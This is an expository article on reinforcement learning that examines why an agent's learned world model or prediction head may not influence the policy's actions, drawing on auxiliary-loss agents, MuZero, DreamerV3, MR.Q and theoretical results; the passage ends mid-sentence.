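# Why learned world models can go unused by the policy

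## A policy and a world model in one network

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. Many such programs also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, usually given an action. In several common designs, the program learns to predict quite well but chooses its actions without using the predictions. In others, the predictions are available but have little effect on which action the program chooses.

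Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, built a small agent with both a policy and a world model. The agent must find a hidden reward in an arena of 8 by 8 cells, starting from a random cell, and at every step it receives a picture of the arena from above. A convolutional neural network $E$ turns the picture $o_t$ into a short list of numbers, $z_t = E(o_t)$, ten in the basic version. Two other small networks read this list. $Q(z,a)$ scores each possible move $a$, and the agent uses the scores to pick its move. $T(z,a)$ predicts how the list will change after move $a$, so $z_t + T(z_t,a_t)$ should be close to $z_{t+1}$. The output of $T$ is used only in a training objective.

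$E$ is usually called the shared encoder, the layers that turn observations into internal features. $Q$ and $T$ are heads, small output modules on top of the encoder, and $T$ is the prediction head. The policy maps observations to a choice of action. Here it consists of the encoder, the $Q$ head and the rule for picking a move from the scores, so $Q$ serves as the policy head. Many other agents instead have a policy head that outputs a probability for each action.

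*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains the field's general terms at length. The environment is everything the agent acts on, and at each step it returns an observation and usually a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. A value function gives the expected sum from a given state if the agent follows a particular policy. A Q-value gives the expected sum if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy, which is why Fang and Stachenfeld's agent can choose moves by comparing Q-values.

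Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures error. This agent has two. The acting loss measures the gap between the score of a move and what the move turned out to be worth: the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next state. The prediction loss is mainly the squared distance between the predicted and the actual $z_{t+1}$. It also contains a term that pushes apart the codes of randomly chosen observations, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivially perfect by mapping every picture to the same point. Leaving aside the details, the agent minimises a weighted sum:

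$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_E,\theta_\pi,\theta_T)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(\theta_E,\theta_\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\theta_E,\theta_T)$$

The encoder's weights $\theta_E$ appear in both losses, the policy head's weights $\theta_\pi$ only in the acting loss, and the prediction head's weights $\theta_T$ only in the prediction loss. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction loss; Fang and Stachenfeld chose their weightings with a small search that compared final scores. The prediction loss is called an auxiliary loss because it is used only to help with the main task. In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), the prediction loss likewise trains the encoder and the predicting modules, while the Q-learning loss trains the encoder and the Q-learning head.

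Deleting $T$ after training would not change the agent's moves. Learning to predict still affects those moves, because the prediction loss helps shape the encoder they depend on.

Whether $T$ counts as a "world model" depends partly on how broadly the term is defined. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that it now covers dynamics models, learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. A narrower definition is more useful for studying whether a policy uses its world model, namely a learned predictor of future observations, states or rewards. $T$ meets this definition, although it predicts only ten numbers, not images.

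### Three routes from prediction to action

Learning to predict can affect behaviour by shaping the shared features during training, by supplying imagined experience or training targets, or by letting the agent query the model when it chooses an action. Zhu gives a similar list. Planning falls under the last two of these. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) defines planning as using a learned or given model to construct imagined future trajectories or plans. It distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses the model to select actions, from background planning, which uses the model to update a policy.

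MR.Q is a recent agent that relies on feature shaping alone. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call it model-free because it neither plans nor simulates trajectories. Its encoder turns a state and an action into an embedding (a list of numbers, like $z$ above), from which a single linear layer predicts the next state's embedding, the reward and whether the episode ends. MR.Q does not quite fit the weighted sum, because the encoder learns from these prediction losses while the policy and the value function train separately on top of it. The policy's inputs are therefore all features shaped by prediction. During training, the value function also takes as input the state-action embedding, which is one linear layer away from the predicted next state. When the agent acts, the policy needs only the embedding of the current state.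 Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same design to agents that learn many tasks at once, again without planning.

DreamerV3, the agent presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), learns its behaviour inside its world model. The model compresses each observation into a code $z_t$ and keeps a running memory $h_t$ of what came before. It learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation. To train the policy (the "actor"), the agent takes a situation from its store of past experience and runs the model and actor forward from there for 16 imagined steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of the imagined states, and the actor learns to favour actions that lead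 to higher returns. In the real environment, the agent samples each action from the actor without using the model to look ahead. The model's encoder and memory still run at every step because the actor takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input.

MuZero consults its model before every move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

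- A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- A prediction function reads a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value estimate.

MuZero combines its learned dynamics, policy and value estimates in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows promising actions through a tree of imagined states until it reaches an action the search has not yet tried. The dynamics function predicts the next state, and the search adds that state to the tree and uses its value estimate to update the actions that led to it. MuZero runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then samples its move in proportion to how often the search took each action. The model only has to predict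 rewards, values and policies, not images of the board or screen.

In MuZero, the search also supplies training targets. The policy output learns to match the search's action probabilities, and the value output learns partly from its value estimates. The prediction losses also train the representation function. Because the model can affect performance in all three ways at once, it is hard to tell from a high score what the model contributed. Hamrick and colleagues switched the search off in some of its roles to find out.

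Murphy points out that decision-time planning lets a designer train a model without rewards and later use it for any reward function, but is much slower. Background planning moves the computation into training. However, Hamrick and colleagues note that the resulting policy is brittle, as model-free agents usually are, when experience at test time falls outside what training covered.

### Four ways a model goes unused at decision time

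Roughly, an agent uses a prediction if changing that prediction, with everything else held fixed, would change the action. An agent can fail this test for quite different reasons.

The simplest reason a policy may not use its world model is that no connection leads from the prediction to the action. In Fang and Stachenfeld's agent, the $Q$ head has no input that could carry the output of $T$, and further training would not change that. The network diagram shows this without any experiment.

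In other networks, a connection exists but the policy ignores it. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in Fast-WAM, a robot policy that learns to predict future video along with actions but doesn't generate the video when it acts. The part of the network that generates actions reads features containing information about the future. Erasing this information changed the actions less than redrawing the random noise the policy starts from, which a diagram of the network would not have shown. For robot policies that do generate video while acting, *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether the video influences their actions or serves only as a training signal.

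A world model can also go unused because it is an optional tool that the agent rarely calls. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on vision-language models (language models that also take images) access to a simulator. In the tasks that involved acting, the agent decided at each step whether to try an action in the simulator or carry it out for real. Simulated outcomes were added to the agent's record of events, so it could use them in later decisions. Some of the agents, which ran on models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4, called the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. The failure here was in the agents' decisions about whether to call the simulator, since they had access to its predictions whenever they did.

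Finally, the model may serve training only, as in DreamerV3. This case overlaps with the missing connection, since Fang and Stachenfeld's prediction head also matters only during training. But their agent's policy learns from real transitions, with the prediction loss only shaping its features, whereas DreamerV3's actor learns from the predicted trajectories. If DreamerV3's model wrongly predicted a high reward for some action, the actor would learn to prefer that action and would keep preferring it even when no forecast was running.

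### How auxiliary prediction entered deep reinforcement learning

The idea of adding a model-learning task to a reinforcement learner goes back at least to the early 1990s. In deep reinforcement learning the landmark is UNREAL, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built at DeepMind. They started from A3C, then a leading agent, whose network combined convolutional layers for vision with a recurrent memory, and added three tasks. In pixel control, extra heads learn which actions would most change each region of the screen. In reward prediction, a head sees three recent frames and says whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Value replay gives the value function further training on stored experience. The combined loss has the familiar form:

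$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UNREAL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{A3C}}+\lambda_{\text{VR}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{VR}}+\lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_c \mathcal{L}_Q^{(c)}+\lambda_{\text{RP}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}}$$

None of the three tasks predicts the next state, so UNREAL has no world model in the full sense. In 2016 Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that learning environment models as auxiliary tasks had not yet been shown to work in visually rich environments. UNREAL did establish the pattern of training a head to improve the encoder. The reward predictor, in their words, "is not used for anything other than shaping the features of the agent". They treated this as an advantage because they could train the predictor on a skewed sample of experience, half of it rewarding, without biasing the policy or the value function.

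The gains were large for their time. On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and games, the average score rose from 54% of an expert human's with A3C to 87% with UNREAL (averaging the best three training runs of each), and UNREAL needed about a tenth of the steps to match A3C's best. In a smaller comparison on three maze levels, however, learning to predict how the pixels would change helped less than learning to control them. Adding a loss for reconstructing the image sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C. Jaderberg and colleagues suspected that reconstruction made the network focus too much on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view.

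Designers had fairly concrete reasons to expect that learning to predict would help the policy. Reward is often rare, so an agent that learns from reward alone may take a long time to develop features that distinguish the states that matter, whereas every step provides a prediction target. Fang and Stachenfeld also warn of representational collapse, in which the encoder gives different states nearly the same code and the policy can no longer tell them apart. A prediction loss counteracts this if it also includes something to rule out the trivial solution of giving every state the same code.

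There is also a theoretical argument, which Fujimoto and colleagues develop from earlier work on linear features. Suppose the estimated value is a weighted sum of features, $Q(s,a)=\mathbf{z}_{sa}^{\top}\mathbf{w}$, and that linear predictors of the reward and of the next features work from the same $\mathbf{z}_{sa}$. Then learning values directly from experience and computing them from the predictors lead to the same solution, and its distance from the true value $Q^\pi$ obeys

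$$|Q(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\Big(\varepsilon_r(s,a)+\max_i|w_i|\;\varepsilon_z(s,a)\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is the error in predicting the reward, $\varepsilon_z$ the summed error in predicting the next features, and $\gamma$ the factor, slightly below 1, by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. Features that predict well are thus features from which one can read off values well, and nothing in the argument requires anyone to run the predictor when choosing an action. The bound is loose (with $\gamma=0.99$ the errors count a hundredfold), and it holds only for the linear case. MR.Q itself departs from that case in order to train stably, and its designers say that they can then no longer assume a linear relationship between features and value.

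So the theory suggests that the features may improve, but it doesn't guarantee better scores in a particular deep network. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), which adds a loss on predicted features to its value network, reports that this loss was crucial for learning in some environments and detrimental in others. It conjectures that the loss helps the network retain information when the reward signal is uninformative.

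## What the network's wiring and training gradients imply

In Fang and Stachenfeld's agent, the prediction head and the policy head both take input from the shared encoder, and neither receives the other's output. Three facts about such an agent follow from its loss function alone, regardless of the task or how accurately the agent predicts.

Let $\hat y=T(z,a;\theta_T)$ be what the prediction head computes from the encoder's features $z$. Training lowers the joint loss $\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ in small steps. The gradient, which is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to the weights, sets the direction of each step. For the three groups of weights it is

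$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_T}=\lambda\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}}{\partial\theta_T},\qquad
\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_\pi}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}}{\partial\theta_\pi},\qquad
\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_E}=\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}}{\partial z}+\lambda\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}}{\partial z}\right)\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta_E}$$

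The gradient for $\theta_T$ doesn't include the acting loss, so reward never trains the prediction head directly. If the head predicts the drifting clouds well and the approaching enemy badly, it gets no direct correction when the agent loses reward to the enemy. Reward affects the head only indirectly, by changing its input features and the situations the agent gets into.

The chosen action does not depend on $\theta_T$, so deleting the prediction head after training leaves the agent's moves unchanged. Changing the head during training would matter, because $\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}/\partial z$ passes through $T$, and a different head would give the encoder different gradients.

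The prediction loss affects the policy only through that pull on the encoder. The policy head then adapts to the changed features under the acting loss. The prediction and acting terms can conflict in the encoder's gradient unless the designer removes the acting term from it, as in MR.Q. This conflict is one reason a prediction loss sometimes lowers the score.

This changes if the designer feeds $\hat y$ into the policy. Overwriting the head can then change the action, and the gradient for $\theta_T$ gains a term $\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}}{\partial\hat y}\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial\theta_T}$ unless the designer blocks it. But this term scales with the policy's sensitivity to $\hat y$, which may be close to zero.

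### A two-feature example

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers. $z_1$ encodes which side the reward is on (positive for right), and $z_2$ encodes the velocity of a ball rolling across the scene. The prediction head predicts how far the ball will move as $\hat y=3z_2$. The policy computes $d=w_1z_1+w_2z_2$ and goes right if $d$ is positive and left if it is negative. If its weights are $(w_1,w_2)=(2,0)$, its choice doesn't depend on $z_2$, the only feature the prediction head uses.

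The table compares this policy with one whose weights are $(2,-1)$, starting from $z=(0.5,\,0.8)$ and then overwriting one feature at a time.

| Features | Prediction $\hat y$ | Weights $(2,0)$ | Weights $(2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As computed | 2.4 | $d=1.0$, right | $d=0.2$, right |
| $z_2$ set to $-0.8$ | $-2.4$ | $d=1.0$, right | $d=1.8$, right |
| $z_2$ set to $1.2$ | 3.6 | $d=1.0$, right | $d=-0.2$, left |
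| $z_1$ set to $-0.5$ | 2.4 | $d=-1.0$, left | $d=-1.8$, left |

With weights $(2,0)$, no change to $z_2$ can affect the action, although a probe trained to read the ball's velocity from the features would score perfectly. With weights $(2,-1)$, the policy uses $z_2$, but reversing the ball's velocity leaves the action unchanged because the reversal only pushes $d$ further in the direction it already had. An experimenter who tried only that intervention and looked only at the action would wrongly conclude that the policy ignores the ball.

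Even the $(2,-1)$ policy does not use the prediction head. It uses the velocity feature directly, so replacing $\hat y=3z_2$ with any other formula would not change $d$.

The example also shows that the two losses can act on different features. Suppose the ball actually moves by 2.0 and the prediction loss is half the squared error. The gradient of that loss with respect to the features is then $(0,\,1.2)$, so it acts only on $z_2$, while the acting loss of the $(2,0)$ policy acts only on $z_1$. Learning about the ball can still help this policy, but only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on some of the same earlier weights in the encoder, so that improving one happens to improve the other.

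### Containing a model, using it and gaining from it

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives definitions that make these distinctions precise. It splits a network into a first stage, $f_1$, which maps the input to an internal space $Z$, and a second stage, $f_2$, which maps $Z$ to the output. The input comes from the world $W$ through an observation function $\alpha$, such as a camera.

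In their terms, $Z$ contains a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $\varphi_1$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from $Z$ to $M$, such that

$$\varphi_1=g\circ f_1\circ\alpha$$

Reading $M$ off the network's internal features with a simple function $g$, usually a linear probe, gives the same answer as working it out from the world. The function must be simple because a complicated enough $g$ could do all the modelling itself, which would make the definition trivial.

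A network's world model need not affect what the network does. Li and colleagues imagine an internal space split into two parts, $Z=Z_1\oplus Z_2$, where $Z_1$ contains a world model and $f_2$ depends only on $Z_2$. The $(2,0)$ policy is a small example of this. They also warn that when $Z$ has many dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out some simple aspect of the world, whether or not $f_2$ uses it.

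To rule such cases out, they call the model causal if it determines some aspect of the output. Let $h$ extract that aspect, which must vary and not be constant. The model is causal if there is a function $\varphi_2$ with

$$h\circ f_2=\varphi_2\circ g$$

A world model is causally complete if $M$ determines the entire output, $f_2=\varphi_2\circ g$. An example of a causal but incomplete model comes from a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative continuations, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones. The model is incomplete because the neuron controlled the tone without determining the next character.

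Read strictly, this definition is more restrictive than the rough test of whether changing a variable changes the action. In the $(2,-1)$ policy, $z_2$ affects the choice, but no aspect of $d$ depends on $z_2$ alone, so only the two features together form a causal model. Li and colleagues expect the equations to hold only approximately in practice, and they allow that a network may combine a world model with assorted heuristics.

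These definitions cover representations of the world's current state and leave the effects of actions to future work, so they are not about predictors like $T$ as such. How they apply also depends on which output we consider. The ball's velocity completely determines the prediction head's output but has no effect on the $(2,0)$ policy's output. Li and colleagues reserve the word "emergent" for a model that cannot simply be read off the network's output. If the output includes a trained forecast, we should more or less expect the network to contain information about the future, so finding it there is weak evidence about the policy.

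Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of world models for robots and vehicles, set a more demanding standard. They call a model "actionable" if it changes a decision and the changed decision is better. Let $D$ be the component that consumes the predictions, such as a planner or policy, let $p$ be the model, and let $U$ measure the outcome. With $h_t$ for the history so far and $\varnothing$ for the absence of a model, the conditions are

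$$D(h_t,p)\neq D(h_t,\varnothing)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}\,[U(D(h_t,p))]>\mathbb{E}\,[U(D(h_t,\varnothing))]$$

The comparison must use the same controller and computing budget, because otherwise the gain might come from extra computation or a stronger underlying policy. The survey also suggests comparing against a simple replanning trigger that uses no prediction, and against a perfect model. In its definition, $D$ can be a learning update as well as a decision, so a model that only supplies training experience, as in DreamerV3, can meet the definition even if the agent never consults the model while acting.

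Three claims need separate evidence: that the features contain information about the future, that the policy causally uses this information, and that using it improves the outcome. A good probe result supports only the first claim. Interventions inside the network can establish the second, and the third requires a matched comparison. If training with a prediction loss improves the outcome, this doesn't show that the policy uses predictions at decision time, since better features may account for the whole improvement. A policy can also rely on a prediction head whose forecasts contain no information about the future.

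### Why reward need not build the connection

Suppose now that the policy can read $z_2$ but starts with $w_2=0$. Let the acting loss be half the squared gap between $d$ and some target $d^*$. The gradient for the missing weight is then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}}{\partial w_2}=\mathbb{E}\,[(d-d^*)\,z_2]$$

On average, training moves $w_2$ away from zero only if the policy's remaining errors are related to the ball's velocity. If $z_1$ is already enough to choose well, the expression is close to zero and the connection stays unused, no matter how accurate the ball forecast is.

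This situation may be quite common, because a reactive policy, one that maps the current state straight to an action, can be optimal on the agent's training tasks. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how little such a policy has to reflect about its environment. They considered an observer who starts out treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely in an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal for one particular non-constant reward function gives the observer exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

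For a world of 64 states and four actions, that comes to 128 bits, or two per state. The full dynamics of that world take $64\times4\times63=16{,}128$ independent probabilities to specify. The policy has to choose the best action in each state, but it doesn't need to record what the other actions would have done. The calculation assumes that the agent sees the full state, and its uniform starting point is a strong idealisation, since real environments are far more regular than a random table of probabilities. The same team adds in an informal post that even the information in an agent's actions is far from showing an internal structure that deserves the name "world model".

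Reward also depends only on what happens, not on how the agent chose its actions. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a version of this for controllers that first generate a possible future and then choose an action to match. For every such controller, there is a direct policy that takes the same actions with the same probabilities. The two produce the same distribution of trajectories, so no return, success rate or safety score computed from trajectories can distinguish them. Reward therefore doesn't favour prediction directly, though it can do so indirectly, for instance if the network that predicts is easier to train.

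Querying a world model also takes computation. Wang and colleagues note that a planner comparing candidate plans with a world model must simulate a separate rollout for each one, which limits how many it can consider before it has to act. Contact control in robotics may need updates within milliseconds, so a correct forecast can arrive too late to use. This matters mostly for designers and for agents that decide for themselves when to call a simulator. It explains less about why a policy would ignore a small prediction head that runs at every step anyway, unless the training objective penalizes computation time.

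Finally, early predictions are wrong. A new prediction head produces something close to noise, and a policy that relied on it would do worse. One can calculate how far this should discourage reliance in a simple linear case. Suppose the best action score depends on a future quantity $y$ with variance $s^2$, and the forecast equals $y$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the policy has no other information about $y$, the weight it should put on the forecast is the weight it would put on $y$ itself, multiplied by

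$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the noise in a forecast has nine times the variance of the signal, the policy should give the forecast a tenth of the weight it would give a noise-free one. The best weight rises as the forecasts improve, so early errors do not rule out later use. But by then the policy may have found a reactive solution that leaves few errors for the forecast to correct.

Despite these arguments, training may still connect a policy to its predictions. If good action depends on something only the forecast supplies, the gradient for $w_2$ is not zero, so training can build the link.

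### When imitation goes through a predicted future

Yu's main results concern systems that learn from demonstrations instead of reward, and they make the gap between using a prediction and gaining from it unusually clear. The paper compares three ways of getting from the history $H$ to an action $A$, where $Y$ is some future outcome, such as a stretch of video:

- Direct imitation learns which action the demonstrator tends to take, $p(A\mid H)$.
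- An imitated world-action model predicts a future from the history, $p(Y\mid H)$, and then infers the action that goes with that future, $p(A\mid H,Y)$.
- World-model policy learning predicts what would follow from each candidate action and picks the action whose outcome scores best.

For direct imitation and the world-action model, Yu assumes the same demonstrations and the same information at the moment of action. Both model classes can represent the true distributions, and training finds the exact optimum with unlimited data. The world-action model must also sample its futures in proportion to their learned probabilities. Under these assumptions the two learn exactly the same policy:

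$$\int p(y\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,y)\,dy=p(a\mid h)$$

If the demonstrator acted only on information contained in the recorded history, both also reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of trajectories.

In one of the paper's small examples, the demonstrations for a given situation contain future 0 with action 0 in 60% of cases and future 1 with action 1 in the other 40%. The world-action model samples a future and takes the matching action, so it chooses action 0 60% of the time, as does direct imitation. Replacing the generated future would change the world-action model's action every time, so its predictions are causally used, but the model does no better than a policy that predicts nothing.

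The network does not compare actions. It forecasts what usually happens when the demonstrator is in charge, averaged over the actions the demonstrator might take. Yu calculates the minimum error of such a forecast when it is used to predict the effect of a particular action. Training cannot remove this error, which equals the mutual information between the action and the outcome, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. For two equally likely actions that lead with certainty to different outcomes, the error is one bit.

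A fully trained world-action model contains more than this forecast. Its two parts can be combined using Bayes' rule to recover $p(Y\mid H,A)$, the distribution of what followed each action in the demonstrations. This distribution can be used to compare actions if the demonstrator sometimes took each of them and no hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome. But the standard procedure for choosing actions only reproduces the demonstrator's behavior. To compare actions, the procedure has to be changed so that it fixes each candidate in turn and scores its predicted result.

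Sometimes the demonstrations do not contain the necessary information. Yu constructs a choice between two actions where the demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first of two possible worlds and 0 in the second. The demonstrations are identical in both. Relative to the best choice, a learner that takes action 1 with probability $p$ loses $(1-p)/2$ in the first world and $p/2$ in the second, so its worst-case loss is at least 1/4 for any $p$. Both imitators always take action 0, so their worst-case loss is 1/2. A single trial of action 1 reveals which world it is, so a learner can choose the better action from then on.

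The equivalence holds for ideal learners, and real systems can depart from it in either direction. During training, seeing the future makes the demonstrator's action easier to infer, and pretraining on video may give the network better features. The paper also shows that if the two imitators' action probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, their trajectory distributions over $T$ steps differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^T$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, this bound is 0.63, so the theorem is compatible with large differences on long tasks. It does imply that a higher score alone doesn't show that a robot policy compares the consequences of its actions.

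### The theorem that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This at first seems to contradict much of the above.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities are fixed, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the full state. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal along with the history. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. Then one can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of any transition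 probability $P$ from the policy alone, with error

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An agent with $n=101$ and $\delta=0.5$ may be only half as successful as the best possible agent, but its behaviour still reveals a good deal about the environment. For a transition that happens half the time, it gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability.

The proof uses either-or goals. To learn how often action $x$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, one gives the agent a goal that involves, for example, 20 attempts at $x$ in $s$. The agent can begin with action $a$, in which case it succeeds if at most $k$ attempts reach $s'$, or with action $b$, in which case it succeeds if more than $k$ do. A competent agent picks the option more likely to succeed, so its first action shows whether the count is likely to exceed $k$. If the true probability is 0.35, an optimal agent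 begins with $b$ for every $k$ up to 6 and with $a$ from 7 onwards. The switch puts the probability at roughly a third, and more attempts make the estimate more precise.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents became competent at longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

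The theorem of Richens and colleagues depends on the agent having a broad range of goals. They prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals concerning the very next state, its policy gives no usable bounds on the transition probabilities. For an agent trained on a single reward function, Harwood and colleagues show that the optimal policy carries only part of the information about the dynamics. Many agents with auxiliary prediction losses are trained this way, so the Richens theorem does not apply to them.

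*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if $\delta$ is below 1/2. The method of proof requires this limit because an agent that flips a fair coin on every either-or goal already achieves half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. The extension also covers agents that cannot see the full state, but only if the goals refer to the underlying states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the dynamics, most obviously when every state looks the same to it.

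The agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its choices across many goals determine the transition probabilities. The theorem holds for any architecture, even an enormous lookup table that lists the right action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They do argue that their result favours building agents with explicit models, since a general agent has to learn the dynamics anyway, but this does not imply that an agent given an explicit model will use it.

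If an agent general enough to satisfy the theorem has a prediction head that its policy does not read, overwriting that head to predict nonsense does not change the agent's choices, so the procedure recovers the same transition probabilities as before. The model in the theorem is a property of the policy, and the prediction head can contain a second model that disagrees with the first.

The procedure can also miss a model that the agent has learned. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might learn how its world works and still act badly, for example because it plans poorly. Its choices would then not reveal what it had learned, but a probe of its internal features might.

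## Agents trained with and without a prediction loss

Researchers usually measure what a prediction loss contributes by training an agent twice, once with the loss and once with its weight $\lambda$ set to zero. If the architecture, acting loss and training data are the same in both runs, the difference in score is the effect of the prediction loss.

An agent trained with a prediction loss can score higher only because the loss improved its features, so a higher score doesn't show that the policy uses the predictions. Even when the policy can read the predictions, training without the loss makes both the predictions and the features worse, and either or both could explain a lower score. The same limit applies to robot policies that learn to predict video along with their actions.

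The condition about training data is hard to meet because a reinforcement learner collects its own experience. An agent whose features improve early will then visit different states and learn from different data. Experimenters can give both agents the same number of steps, but the measured effect of the prediction loss still includes the effect of this difference in data.

### MR.Q on many tasks

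Obando-Ceron and colleagues suspected that agents owe much of their success at planning with a world model to the features they acquire while learning it. So they compared MR.Q, which keeps the prediction losses but never plans, with a recent agent called Newt. Newt trains one world model across all its tasks and, before each action, searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted return.

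The benchmark has 200 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots and Atari games, and each task comes with a written instruction. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in every domain after 10 million steps of training, where earlier work typically used 100 million. When a single agent learned all 200 tasks together, MR.Q led mostly early in training. After 2 million steps its average normalized score was 0.11 and Newt's was 0.08, but they finished at about the same level. Obando-Ceron and colleagues then trained both agents further on each of 28 tasks that neither had seen. MR.Q went from 0.13 to 0.62 after 200,000 steps, while Newt went from 0.09 to 0.55. MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks.

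So these tasks don't require an agent to plan, at least with this much training. But the comparison doesn't measure what prediction losses contribute, because Newt also learns from them and the two agents differ in many other ways.

The ablation (an experiment that removes one component) comes closer, although it removes MR.Q's entire encoder along with the prediction losses. This leaves TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, which here reads the raw state and a numerical encoding of the instruction. MR.Q beat TD3 in three of four domains and roughly tied with it in the fourth. But TD3 also matched or beat Newt in all four, so some of MR.Q's advantage over Newt probably doesn't come from prediction.

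The study also reports that MR.Q's features are richer. On a set of 12 tasks, capturing 95% of their variance took 89 dimensions, against 21 without the encoder. This comparison is hard to interpret because the second figure seems to describe raw inputs, not learned features. Most of those inputs are the 512 numbers that encode the instruction, which form only 12 distinct vectors across the 12 tasks. A more informative result is that, without the encoder, far more units in the value network became dormant, meaning that they hardly responded to any input.

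A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of predictive representations. It adds them to PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trains it separately on two simulated robots, with no planning. Plain PPO gained little or nothing from larger networks, and on one robot some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. With the predictive representations, PPO scored higher than plain PPO at all four network sizes.

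### Removing the loss from an agent that also plans

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, removed only the prediction loss, but their agent uses its model for more than shaping features. The agent trains its model with two losses. A value-aware loss, of the kind MuZero uses, trains the model to predict a next state that has the right value. An auxiliary loss trains it to predict the features that the encoder computes once the next state arrives.

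In seven tasks, the agent controlled a simulated humanoid or dog. Without the auxiliary loss, which trains the model to predict the next state's features, the agent failed completely on the humanoid tasks and struggled on all the dog tasks. It also made no progress on the humanoid tasks with the auxiliary loss but without the value-aware one, so it needed both. The auxiliary loss probably helps because value estimates are poor early in training, so a model that only has to match them learns little, whereas the next state's features give it something meaningful to predict before those estimates improve.

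Removing the auxiliary loss doesn't isolate its effect on the features. The agent also uses its model to generate some of the data that trains the value function and policy, and to refine each action by searching ahead. Removing the loss could harm the features, the generated data and the search at once.

The paper's main subject is a flaw in the value-aware loss, which appears when the model is stochastic, meaning that it draws its prediction at random from a distribution. Let $\hat x$ be the sampled prediction, $x'$ the real next state and $V$ the value function. If the two samples are independent, the expected loss is

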